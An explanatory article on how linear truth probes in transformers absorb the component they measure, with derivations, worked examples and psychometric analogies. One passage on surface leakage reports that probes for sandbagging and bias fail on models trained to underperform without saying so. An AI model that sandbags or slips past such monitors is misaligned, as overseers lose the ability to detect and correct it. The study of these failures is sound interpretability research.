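# Leakage from a transformer component into the linear probe that measures it

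## How a linear probe reads the residual stream

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The probe is a direction in activation space, sometimes with a threshold. Projecting an input's activation onto that direction gives a score, and a high score counts as one class and a low score as the other. Researchers have fitted probes on language models to detect toxicity, sentiment, deception and whether statements are true. One practical advantage is that a probe can flag a property with a fraction of the compute needed to run a second model as a monitor (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

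A probe can also measure individual parts of the network. With a direction that separates true statements from false ones, one can check whether a given layer's output points toward the true side or the false side. This use depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, builds its activations.

### The running vector

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed entry looked up for that token, then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (FFN, also called the MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework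 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

Write h for the vector entering a block, a for what attention adds and f for what the FFN adds. Then

g = h + a  (after attention)

h′ = g + f  (after the FFN)

and h′ goes on to the next block as its h. The vectors a and f are the contributions of the two components. Since every block does the same, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus a long list of contributions, and each item on the list is a vector that one can examine on its own. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, call this the property on which after-the-fact interpretation of transformers generally rests.

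The sum does not make the contributions causally independent. The FFN takes g as its input, so f would change if a changed. But as bookkeeping the sum is exact, and it stays exact under projection. For any direction v,

v·h′ = v·h + v·a + v·f.

The score of the whole stream is the sum of the scores of its parts.

A component's contribution is the vector that is added to the stream, which may differ from the output of the component's last matrix, so the vector has to be recorded at the right point. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) checks every decomposition by adding a and f and comparing the sum with the actual change in the stream. The median relative error is about one part in ten million. On Google's Gemma-2, the check at first failed with a median error of 0.94, because the model rescales each component's output before adding it to the stream. Recording the vectors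 after the rescaling brought the error back down.

### Minimal pairs

The vector at the end of a sentence reflects the sentence's truth, but subject, grammar and style also affect it and can vary far more across a dataset than truth does. Minimal pairs control for these other features. A minimal pair is two sentences on the same template, one true and one false, that differ in a single content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet."

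As an idealisation, suppose that the activation for each sentence is a sum: a shared part s for the topic and the wording, a truth part (+t for the true sentence, −t for the false one), and a remainder r that belongs to the particular word. Subtracting gives

(s + t + r₁) − (s − t + r₂) = 2t + (r₁ − r₂).

The subtraction removes the Sun and the template, leaving the difference in truth and any other differences between "star" and "planet". Across many pairs about unrelated things, these other differences should point in many directions, while the truth difference keeps pointing in one. The subtraction does not remove a property that consistently accompanies truth across the pairs, such as being the more familiar phrase.

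Vicidomini ends every sentence with a full stop and reads the residual stream there, so the last token is the same in both sentences of a pair and the identity of the changed word cannot enter directly. Vicidomini creates the false sentence by swapping a word, because inserting "not" would shift the later tokens and add a separate signal for negation.

### Three ways to fit a truth axis

A truth axis is a probe direction fitted to separate true from false statements. There are three common ways to get one from the activations at a chosen layer.

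The difference of class means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and computing it requires no optimisation.

The top singular vector of the matrix D, whose rows are the pair differences dᵢ, is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·dᵢ)². This is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. Squaring removes the sign, so swapping "true" and "false" within a pair does not affect the axis. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis to call true. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used a forerunner of this method, which normalised the pair differences, took their first principal component and set its sign from the labels.

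Logistic regression learns a weight vector w such that σ(w·h) predicts the probability that a statement is true, where h is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) subtract the mean activation, fit one w at every layer, and call it that layer's truth direction.

The difference of means points from the average false statement to the average true one. The top singular vector points along the largest difference within pairs, whether or not that difference has a consistent sign. Logistic regression points in the direction that best separates the classes, so it tilts away from directions whose variation makes them harder to separate.

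The relation between the two closed-form methods is easy to make exact. For n pairs with mean difference d̄,

(1/n) Σ (v·dᵢ)² = (v·d̄)² + variance of v·dᵢ.

The difference of means maximises the first term on the right, while the singular vector maximises both terms together. The two axes nearly coincide when the pairs agree, but otherwise the singular vector can align with a different feature. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the top singular vector aligned closely with the direction for negation (cosine 0.959, where 1 means identical directions) and hardly at all with the general truth direction (0.157).

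Logistic regression usually classifies better, but its direction w is not necessarily a better guess at what the model itself uses. On 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Vicidomini's singular-vector axis ranked the true statement above the false one 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for a logistic probe on the same activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added each kind of direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model moved toward labelling them true, where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant the confidence it shows on true statements. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and high-stakes situations but the reverse for sycophancy, so the pattern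 is at most a tendency.

### AUC, class gap and d′

Projecting a vector onto an axis turns it into one number. Suppose the vectors for three true statements project to 1, 3 and 5, and those for three false statements project to −2, 0 and 2.

The class gap is the mean for true statements minus the mean for false ones, which here is 3 − 0 = 3. It has the same units as the activations, and its sign shows which class has the higher mean.

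The effect size d′ is the class gap divided by the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread within a class. Here the gap is 3 and each class has a standard deviation of 2, so d′ = 3/2 = 1.5.

AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, with ties counting as half. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception pairs a true statement scoring 1 with a false one scoring 2), so AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for chance.

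Multiplying all six numbers by ten raises the class gap to 30 but doesn't change d′ or AUC. This matters when comparing models, because their activations can differ greatly in scale. At the layer where truth was most readable, Vicidomini measured an FFN class gap of 0.092 in Llama-3.2-1B and 3.843 in Gemma-2-2B, about 42 times as large. The corresponding d′ values were 0.54 and 0.94.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the axis sorts the statements backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the AUC was close to 0, so the probes were reliably wrong. AUC can also be used to find faults in the data. At the embedding layer, before any block has computed anything, it should be exactly 0.5 for sentences that end in the same token. When Vicidomini left off the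 full stop, the AUC there averaged 0.534 across six models, because the probe could read the changed word itself.

All of these figures should come from statements not used to fit the axis. Both members of a minimal pair have to be on the same side of the split, or their shared topic leaks from the training set into the test set.

### From finding the direction to asking what builds it

Before Marks and Tegmark, three other groups (Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Li and colleagues) had trained classifiers on language models' internal activations to detect truth. Levinstein and Herrmann had objected that some of these classifiers failed on simple negated statements. A probe might be detecting something that only correlates with truth in its training data.

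*The Geometry of Truth* tested LLaMA-2 models on cleaner material: short, uncontroversial statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a true and a false prompt and found that the residual stream over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation affected whether the model called the statement true. Probes trained at those positions also worked across topics. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood differ, which is decent evidence that the truth probes measured more than plausibility.

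Later work has narrowed the claim. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change with the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt, and that they appear later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts. The direction is still easy to find for plain factual statements, which raises the question of how it gets there. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe shows that a concept is readable from the activations, but not which computations made it readable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible mechanism, in which a small transformer compares the attribute it predicted with the one that appears in the text, and the mismatch becomes linearly readable. But this toy model has no FFN, so it can't show how attention and the FFN divide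 the work in a full-sized model.

To audit or repair how a model handles facts, it would help to know which part supplies the signal and which part, if any, degrades it.

### The usual procedure

The additive stream suggests a cheap way to find out:

1. Choose a layer, often the one where truth is most readable, and fit a truth axis v on the stream there.
2. Run held-out true and false statements through the model and record the contributions a and f at the blocks of interest.
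3. Project each contribution onto v and compute its class gap or d′.
4. Read the sign. A positive value means that the component adds to the separation between true and false, and a negative value means that it works against it.

Because projection preserves sums, the class gap of h′ is the sum of the gaps of h, a and f. If the stream enters a block with a gap of 2.0, and attention adds 1.5 and the FFN subtracts 0.5, the stream leaves with a gap of 3.0. One would then say that attention wrote toward truth and the FFN wrote against it. This requires no retraining, and one forward pass per statement gives a reading for every component.

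The idea has a precedent in direct logit attribution, which projects each component's output onto the direction that raises the score of a particular next word. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) applied the same arithmetic to the difference between questions about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and questions about real ones. In Gemma 2-2B-it, the gap between the two kinds of question was +42.3 for the MLP contributions, summed over layers, and +7.5 for the attention contributions. Together these make up the +49.8 gap in the stream near the end of the network. They concluded that the MLPs carry most of the signal.

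They built their axis, however, from the model's output weights, subtracting the directions that promote confident openings such as "The" from those that promote cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". This axis may not capture what the model knows about an entity, but no layer's output was used to build it. Vicidomini ran the procedure with axes fitted on the residual stream itself, and the sign of the FFN's reading depended on where in the block the axis was fitted.

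Each vector h′ used to fit a truth axis is the sum h + a + f, so it includes the FFN output f. The researcher then projects f onto that axis and treats the sign as a fact about the FFN, but the axis may not be independent of f.

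## What it means for a probe to contain the component it measures

A probe contains a component when the component's contribution is one of the terms in the activations used to fit the probe. For example, f is a term in h′, so an axis fitted on h′ contains the component that contributes f.

Whether a probe contains a component depends on the layer and token position at which it is fitted, not on the choice of statements. A probe fitted on the output of the sixteenth block contains the attention and FFN contributions of the first sixteen blocks and none of the later ones. Later contributions depend causally on the earlier ones, but this does not make them part of the probe. An FFN's output at the word "Sun" is not a term in the vector at the full stop. Its information can reach the full stop only through attention, and it then counts as part of an attention contribution.

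Within a single block, the axis can be fitted in two natural places. Vicidomini calls an axis fitted on the block's output h′ a post frame, and one fitted on g, the state just before the FFN adds its output, a pre frame. The post frame contains both the attention contribution a and the FFN contribution f. The pre frame contains a but not f, so switching between the frames changes only whether the FFN contribution is included.

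### The self term

Let m_g be the mean of g over true statements minus its mean over false ones, and let m_f be the same difference for f. Since h′ = g + f, the mean difference of the output is m_g + m_f. A difference-of-means axis fitted on the output points along that sum. Scaled to length one, it is

v = (m_g + m_f) / |m_g + m_f|.

The class gap of f on this axis is v·m_f, because the mean of the projections equals the projection of the mean. Substituting for v gives

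post-frame reading = (m_g·m_f + |m_f|²) / |m_g + m_f|.

On the pre frame the axis is m_g / |m_g|, and the same step gives

pre-frame reading = m_g·m_f / |m_g|.

The cross term, m_g·m_f, is positive when the FFN's class difference points the same way as the difference already in the stream, and negative when it points against it. The post-frame reading also includes the self term, |m_f|² / |m_g + m_f|. This is a squared length divided by a length, so it is positive whenever the FFN's average output differs between true and false statements, whatever the direction of that difference.

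The self term is correct to include when the question is how much of the output's separation each component supplies. The post-frame readings for g and f then add up to the total. Palit and colleagues ask a question of this kind when they trace a probe's score back to the features that made a concept detectable. The self term becomes a problem when a researcher takes a positive reading as evidence that the FFN agrees with a truth direction that exists independently of it. On the post frame, any class difference the FFN writes adds |m_f|² to its own reading, so the reading turns negative only if the FFN's opposition to the rest of the stream is larger than that.

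### A two-dimensional example

If m_g = (1, 0) and m_f = (−0.4, 0.8), then before the FFN adds its output, true and false statements differ only along the first coordinate, by one unit. The FFN reduces this difference by 0.4 and adds a difference of 0.8 along the second coordinate.

The cross term is m_g·m_f = −0.4, and the squared length is |m_f|² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The output difference is m_g + m_f = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The readings are therefore

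post frame: (−0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = +0.40

pre frame: −0.4 / 1 = −0.40.

Two researchers using the same model, statements and vector f would report opposite findings about whether the FFN writes toward truth or against it.

Both numbers are correct projections. Along the old axis, the separation fell from 1 to 0.6. Along the new axis, it rose from 0.6 to 1. The class difference had length 1 before the FFN wrote and has length 1 afterwards, so what the FFN did was turn it by about 53 degrees. This holds for any pure rotation. Adding the numerators of the two readings gives

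2 m_g·m_f + |m_f|² = |m_g + m_f|² − |m_g|²,

which is zero when the length doesn't change. A component that rotates the class difference without lengthening it will always get equal and opposite readings on the two frames.

### When the sign reverses

The pre-frame reading is negative when m_g·m_f < 0. The post-frame reading is positive when m_g·m_f > −|m_f|². The sign therefore reverses exactly when

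−|m_f|² < m_g·m_f < 0,

that is, when the FFN opposes the earlier class difference by less than its own squared length. Since d′ is the class gap divided by a positive number, its sign reverses under the same condition.

The table keeps m_g = (1, 0) and varies the FFN's write.

| m_f | pre-frame reading | post-frame reading |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.40 | −0.32 |
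| (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0 | +0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | +0.40 | +0.74 |

In the top three rows, the FFN opposes the earlier axis by the same amount. The rows differ only in how much the FFN writes perpendicular to that axis, and this difference alone moves the post-frame reading from −0.40 to +0.40. The reading crosses zero when the perpendicular write is about 0.49.

The condition can also be stated in terms of relative size. Let r be the length of m_f divided by the length of m_g, and let c be the cosine between them. The sign reverses when c lies between −r and 0. If the FFN's class difference is at least as long as the one already in the stream, any opposing write short of an exactly opposite one reads as positive. If it is a fifth as long, only cosines between −0.2 and 0 reverse. That range still includes mild opposition, since two unrelated directions in a stream of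 1,536 dimensions (the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B) typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in either direction.

The post-frame reading is at least as high as the pre-frame reading in every row of the table, and this must hold for difference-of-means axes fitted and read on the same means. The FFN's gap is the output's gap minus the gap of g. Of all unit-length directions, the post frame maximizes the output's gap and the pre frame maximizes the gap of g. Moving from the pre frame to the post frame therefore cannot lower the output's gap or raise that of g, so it cannot lower the difference between them. A negative post-frame reading thus implies a negative pre-frame reading, but a positive post-frame reading does not determine the sign of the pre-frame one.

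### Zero is the wrong null

Suppose now that the FFN's write has nothing to do with the earlier axis, so that m_g·m_f = 0. The pre-frame reading is zero, as one would want. The post-frame reading is

|m_f|² / √(|m_g|² + |m_f|²),

which is positive. With m_g = (1, 0) and m_f = (0, 0.8) it is 0.50, higher than the +0.40 of the worked example. A researcher who tests whether the post-frame reading is above zero is testing whether the FFN writes any class difference, and most components of a trained network probably do.

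Vicidomini checked this on synthetic data with a known answer. A component planted with circular agreement with the axis lost that agreement on the pre frame, while one planted with genuine alignment kept it.

How large the baseline is depends on how many components share in building the axis. Suppose k components write class differences of equal length L, all at right angles to one another. Their sum has length L√k. The product of any one of them with the sum is L², because the products with the others are all zero. The cosine between one component and the fitted axis is therefore

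L² / (L · L√k) = 1/√k.

This cosine is 0.71 for two writers, 0.50 for four and 0.10 for a hundred. No two writers point in similar directions, yet each appears to point toward truth. Even 0.10 is about four times the typical cosine between unrelated directions in 1,536 dimensions.

Real components differ in size. If they remain orthogonal, the baseline cosine for component i is its length divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared lengths. Estimating the baseline from the number of layers can therefore mislead. If a stream contains thirty contributions but three supply nearly all the class difference in roughly equal parts, those three have baselines near 1/√3, or 0.58. The components researchers are most likely to notice, those with large class differences, also have the largest self terms.

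#### Whole layers and single heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of the vectors written by its attention heads. If a layer contains j of the k vectors that make up the probe, and these are orthogonal and of equal length, its baseline cosine is √(j/k). With four attention layers of sixteen heads each, there are 64 vectors, so a single head has a baseline of 1/√64, or about 0.13, and a whole layer has a baseline of √(16/64) = 0.50. The same holds for an FFN, whose output is a sum over thousands of neurons. Containment is therefore a serious problem for readings of whole layers but usually a small one for a single head or neuron.

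That reassurance is limited because the heads of a layer may write in similar directions. If all sixteen heads in a layer write the same vector u, the layer's squared length is 256|u|², but the heads' own squared lengths add up to only 16|u|². The other fifteen sixteenths are cross terms between heads of the same layer. Each head seems to align with an axis outside itself, although much of that alignment is with other heads in the layer. A researcher who wants to know whether the layer aligns with the rest of the stream has to exclude the whole layer.

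The other limit concerns d′, which divides the gap by the spread of the same component's projections, so a small component doesn't necessarily have a small d′. If a contribution's spread s is the same in every direction, its d′ along its own class difference is |m_f|/s, and its d′ on the axis is that value times its cosine with the axis. A head with a d′ of 2 along its own class difference and a baseline cosine of 0.10 would then have a d′ of 0.2 on the axis. If its outputs vary little along the fitted axis, its d′ there can be much higher.

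### Other ways of fitting the axis

The derivation so far used the difference of means, but the self term exists for a broader family of probes. Let m be the mean difference of the training activations, and consider any fit of the form w = A·m, where A is a positive semidefinite matrix: a symmetric matrix for which xᵀAx is at least zero for every vector x. With m = m_g + m_f, the FFN's gap becomes

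(m_fᵀ A m_g + m_fᵀ A m_f) / |w|.

The self term is now m_fᵀ A m_f / |w|, and it can't be negative because of how A is defined. Setting A to the identity matrix gives the difference of means. A diagonal A covers the common practice of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before taking the means.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, uses the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix as A. Marks and Tegmark use this version of their difference-of-means probe when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements. It gives more weight to directions in which statements of the same class vary little, which can greatly enlarge the self term. Suppose m_g = (1, 0) and m_f = (0, 0.1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with within-class variances of 1 and 0.01. The FFN's class difference is a tenth as long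 as the one in the stream, and its cosine with the difference-of-means axis is 0.10. Discriminant analysis multiplies the second coordinate by 100 because it varies so little within each class. This gives w = (1, 10) and a cosine of 0.995, so the FFN's write dominates the axis even though it is short.

Excluding the FFN from the fit also changes A, because f affects how much h′ varies within each class. The cross term may then change for reasons unrelated to the self term. The rule that containment can change a sign only from negative to positive holds strictly when both fits use the same A.

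#### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has no closed form, but its solution has a useful structure. With a penalty of strength λ/2 on the squared length of w, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and pᵢ is the probability of "true" that the fitted probe assigns. If the threshold carries no penalty, the weights on the true statements and those on the false statements have equal totals. So w is again a difference of class means, except that each statement counts in proportion to the probability that the probe gave to the wrong answer. Statements that the probe misclassifies count most, and those it classifies correctly and confidently hardly count at all.

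The FFN is a term in every xᵢ, so it still shifts the axis toward its own class difference. That shift is now along the FFN's weighted mean difference, while the reported class gap uses the unweighted mean difference. The self term is the product of these two vectors. It is usually positive, but it is no longer a square, so it can be negative if the FFN behaves differently on hard statements than on easy ones.

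How far this departs from the earlier formulas depends on the penalty. A very strong penalty keeps all the probabilities near one half when the classes are balanced, and the axis approaches the difference of means. With no penalty and perfectly separable classes, logistic regression converges to the separator with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note. That separator depends only on the statements closest to the boundary. Bajwa and Poesio set the penalty to 10 on standardised activations, so their probes lie somewhere between these cases, but the penalty alone doesn't determine the size of the self term.

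#### The singular-vector axis

The top singular vector v of the pair differences dᵢ satisfies

v ∝ Σ (v·dᵢ) dᵢ.

A pair's influence grows with both the length of its difference dᵢ and the projection of dᵢ on the axis, so doubling dᵢ quadruples the influence. Each dᵢ is the sum of a difference in g and a difference in f, so the FFN has the most influence on the pairs where its output differs most.

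Vicidomini tested whether a few pairs with long difference vectors controlled the fit by rescaling every pair difference to the same length. In four Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between the new and old axes was between 0.966 and 0.984, and AUC on held-out statements changed by at most 0.016. The pairs with long differences were evidently not the main source of the axis in these models. Rescaling a difference doesn't remove f from it, so the test provides no evidence about containment.

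The singular vector can also pick up variation that has no consistent class sign. Suppose every pair has a difference of (1, 0) in g, while the difference in f alternates between (0, 2) and (0, −2). The FFN's mean class difference is zero, so the difference-of-means axis points along the first coordinate, as it should. The sum of squares is four times as large along the second coordinate, so the singular vector points there and misses the class signal. The FFN has shaped this axis even though its mean reading on it is zero. Something similar happened in an early analysis of Vicidomini's data that pooled eight kinds of fact in a Qwen model. The pooled axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for statements about continents alone.

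### Why more data and held-out statements do not help

The self term can make a probe look better than it is, as overfitting can. The usual remedies for overfitting don't correct for it, because the self term is a property of the population of statements and not of the sample.

To see this, write M_f for the FFN's true mean difference over all possible minimal pairs, and m_f for its average over n training pairs. The average squared length of the sample version is

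|M_f|² + T/n,

where T is the variance of the FFN's pair differences, summed over all coordinates. The T/n part is noise that the axis has absorbed from the training pairs. With |M_f|² = 0.8 and T = 40, the total is 1.6 for 50 pairs and 0.96 for 250, and it approaches 0.8 as n grows. If the researcher fits the axis on one set of pairs and projects f from another, the noise in the two sets is independent and T/n drops out on average, however small the sample. The |M_f|² stays. The FFN writes the same average difference on new statements as on the old ones, and the axis already points partly along it.

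Testing on held-out statements does not remove containment, because the FFN that produces the held-out contributions is the same one whose output shaped the axis. Containment therefore also differs from double dipping, in which researchers select a result and test it on the same data. Vicidomini took the usual precaution of computing the axis from training pairs and the projections from held-out ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, at the layer where truth was most readable, the FFN's class gap was +0.730, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 over five random splits, yet the gap became negative when the axis excluded the FFN.

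A permutation test doesn't detect this problem either. It swaps "true" and "false" at random within pairs, repeats the whole analysis many times and checks whether the real result stands out. Vicidomini uses one to decide whether a truth axis exists at a given block, and the test is well suited to that. Applied to the FFN's reading, it would compare the real value with values from shuffled data, in which the FFN has no systematic class difference. The self term is present only in the real data, so it would register as a significant effect.

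### The same problem in test scoring

Psychologists faced a closely related problem long before anyone probed a neural network. The designer of an exam or questionnaire wants to know whether each question, or item, measures the same thing as the rest. A simple check is to correlate scores on the item with total scores, but the total includes the item.

In the 1930s Richardson, in *Notes on the Rationale of Item Analysis*, worked out what this correlation consists of. If all n items have the same standard deviation, the correlation of item i with the total is

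Σₖ rᵢₖ / √(Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ),

where rᵢₖ is the correlation between items i and k. The sum in the numerator runs over all the items, including i itself, and rᵢᵢ = 1. If the items are completely unrelated, the numerator is 1, the denominator is √n and the correlation is 1/√n, the same baseline as for k orthogonal writers. Richardson illustrated the formula with 25 items from an achievement test. Had those items had nothing in common, each would still have correlated at 0.20 with the total. The manual page Lertap 5's *Part-whole inflation* warns that the inflation can be noticeable in tests of about 30 items or fewer, where the baseline is 0.18 or more.

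The standard remedy is to remove the item from the total before computing the correlation. Metsämuuronen's *Dimension-corrected discrimination index* (2025) attributes this item–rest correlation to Henrysson's *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis* (1963). *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction* (Zijlmans, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2019) writes it as the correlation between the item score Xᵢ and the rest score R = X − Xᵢ, where X is the total. The study simulated 20-item tests with 200 or 1,000 test takers and compared four ways of choosing which items to keep. The corrected correlation and one method derived from it came closest to the ideal order.

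The effect is clearest when items contribute unequally to the total. The easystats documentation page *Discrimination and Item-Total Correlation of Questionnaire Items* treats four properties of cars (cylinders, gears, carburettors and horsepower) as questionnaire items. Horsepower runs into the hundreds and the other three are small numbers, so horsepower makes up almost all of the total, and its correlation with the total is 1.00. Removing horsepower from the total lowers that correlation to 0.88. Gears contribute very little to the total, so removing them changes their correlation only from −0.12 to −0.13. A large FFN contribution affects the probe in the same way that horsepower affects this total.

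Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, observes that test designers routinely correct the correlations for single items but report uncorrected ones for subscales. Evans can find no good reason for the difference. For unrelated items of equal variance, the correlation between a subscale and the total is the square root of the subscale's share of the items, which matches the √(j/k) for a layer of j heads. With four items out of twelve, it is 0.577. This baseline is larger for subscales, which go uncorrected, than for single items. Evans simulated 5,000 people answering at random and found that subscales correlated with the total at 0.57 to 0.59, but with one another at between −0.01 and 0.01. The large sample made the estimate of the artefact more precise but did not reduce the artefact itself.

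The correction removes only one source of error. Metsämuuronen argues that both the raw and the corrected correlation underestimate the true association between item and score, particularly for very easy or very hard items, because of limits in the correlation coefficient itself. Similarly, a pre-frame reading can be free of the FFN's self term and still use an axis that measures something other than truth.

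The correspondence with the transformer is exact within a block. The output h′ corresponds to the total score, f to the item score, and g = h′ − f to the rest score, so fitting the axis on g is the item–rest correction. This removes the FFN's entire effect, because the model computes g before the FFN adds its output. The correction is less complete for an FFN several blocks earlier. Dropping a question from an exam leaves the other answers unchanged, but subtracting the earlier FFN's output from the stream doesn't remove its effect on the blocks in between, which have already used that output to compute their own contributions.

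## Which measurements are affected and which are not

Researchers could easily mistake containment for one of several other problems that can make a probe's result look better than it is. Fresh data or cleaner text will fix some of those problems but won't remove the self term. For some questions, the self term isn't a problem.

### Double dipping

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned brain researchers against double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. The selection favours measurements in which noise happened to resemble the effect being sought, and the analysis then counts that noise as an effect.

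The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated brain region that responds equally to two conditions, A and B. The researcher locates the region by searching for places where the response to A exceeds the response to another condition, D. This search tends to select places where noise raised the response to A. In the same data, the region shows a false difference between A and B, significant at p < 0.01. Locating the region with independent data removes the distortion.

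The distortion can be large. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* simulated two classes of 80 samples, each with 20,000 features of pure noise, so no classifier could truly beat 50 per cent accuracy. Selecting the features whose class means differed by more than 0.10 across the whole dataset gave a test accuracy of 91 per cent, while selecting them on the training samples alone gave 45 to 56 per cent. With 80 samples per class, the difference between two means of pure noise has a standard deviation of √(2/80), or about 0.16, so thousands of features pass the threshold by chance. When selection uses the whole dataset, the test samples contribute to these chance differences, so a classifier that learns the differences also scores well on the test samples.

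Containment doesn't arise by chance, so testing on new statements doesn't remove it. A study can have both containment and selection bias. If a researcher measures thirty layers and reports the one with the highest FFN reading, part of that reading is due to chance and will shrink on new statements, but the self term will not.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a problem more closely related to containment. Rubinov argues that many studies of brain networks present existing knowledge as a new discovery because researchers never check whether known facts already explain the result, and estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing the new finding against it. Similarly, a post-frame reading should be compared with the value that the FFN's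 own presence would produce, not with zero.

### Surface leakage

A probe can also succeed because the text reveals the label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Evidence of the behaviour often appeared in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning. Removing this evidence from the text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

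The same study trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probes' AUC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51 compared with 0.89, so the probes were barely better than chance when the text didn't name the behaviour.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, whose AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 without the most predictive words. If those words had been the only cue, the AUC should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the probes scored the benign request higher in nearly every pair of malicious and benign requests, so they were still responding to something in the text that was now associated with the wrong label. Format can have a similar effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model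 recognises a test responded mainly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks, and failed on free-form prompts.

Surface leakage affects what the axis measures, while containment concerns whether a component helped to build it. Excluding the FFN from the fit doesn't remove surface leakage. If a truth probe actually tracks familiar phrasing, the result would still show whether the FFN writes toward familiar phrasing, not truth. Cleaning the text doesn't remove containment either. Vicidomini's final full stop keeps the changed word from entering the probe directly, but the FFN's output at the full stop is still part of the activations.

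### Accounting for the final separation

An axis used to measure how much of the final separation each component supplied should be computed from the stream that includes all of their outputs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the post-frame gaps of the incoming stream and the FFN are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to the full separation of 1. The pre-frame gaps are 1 and −0.40, which add up to only 0.60 because the pre frame misses what the FFN wrote at right angles to it.

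In this example, the FFN supplied 40 per cent of the final separation, but the separation would be no smaller without it, because the class difference has length 1 either way. Although its share of the final separation is positive, the FFN wrote against the axis that existed when it wrote, with a reading of −0.40 on that axis.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use this kind of accounting to find which components make a model favour one answer over another. They run two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model on their own and subtract one final-layer activation from the other. Scaled to length one, this difference is the target direction t. They then run two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the change Δo in each component's internal output. The component's score is

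S = Δo · (Wᵀt) = (WΔo) · t,

where W is the matrix through which the component writes to the stream. The right-hand side is the projection of the change in the component's contribution onto t. The scores therefore add up to the total change along t.

The components also contribute to t, because the activations for "Paris" and "Rome" are sums of contributions too. But t comes from the bare answers, whereas the components are scored on the prompts. A component's own part in its score is the product of what it writes for the bare answers and what it writes for the prompts. This product can be negative, and it is positive when the component writes similar differences in both cases. Saurez and colleagues hypothesize that the components responsible for an answer do this, so the overlap between component and axis is what is being tested here.

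The test of the hypothesis measured how well the selected components reproduced the full model's behaviour. In one task, the model continues a sentence in which Mary and Bob go to a store and Bob gives a bottle to someone. In GPT-2 Small, the selected circuit's distance from the full model was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is best, compared with 0.03 for two established gradient-based methods. This is somewhat worse, but it is evidence about what the components do, not only about how their outputs project onto the probe's direction.

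### Probes fitted on one component alone

Fitting a probe on a single component's output might seem to isolate that component from the rest of the stream. In fact it makes containment complete. A difference-of-means axis fitted on f alone is m_f / |m_f|, and the class gap of f on this axis is

m_f · m_f / |m_f| = |m_f|.

The whole reading is the self term. In the two-dimensional example it is √0.8, or about 0.89, which is higher than on either frame, and it would be the same if the FFN wrote in the opposite direction. Such a probe can show that true and false statements can be told apart using the FFN's output, but not whether that output moves the stream toward "true" or "false".

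In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about attention heads. They wanted to translate each head's output into the words it favours, to find out how a model counts objects in an image. An existing tool, AttentionLens, trains a separate linear map for each head to predict the model's final output from that head's output alone. Che and colleagues object that this training tends to make every head look like a source of the answer, including heads that do something else.

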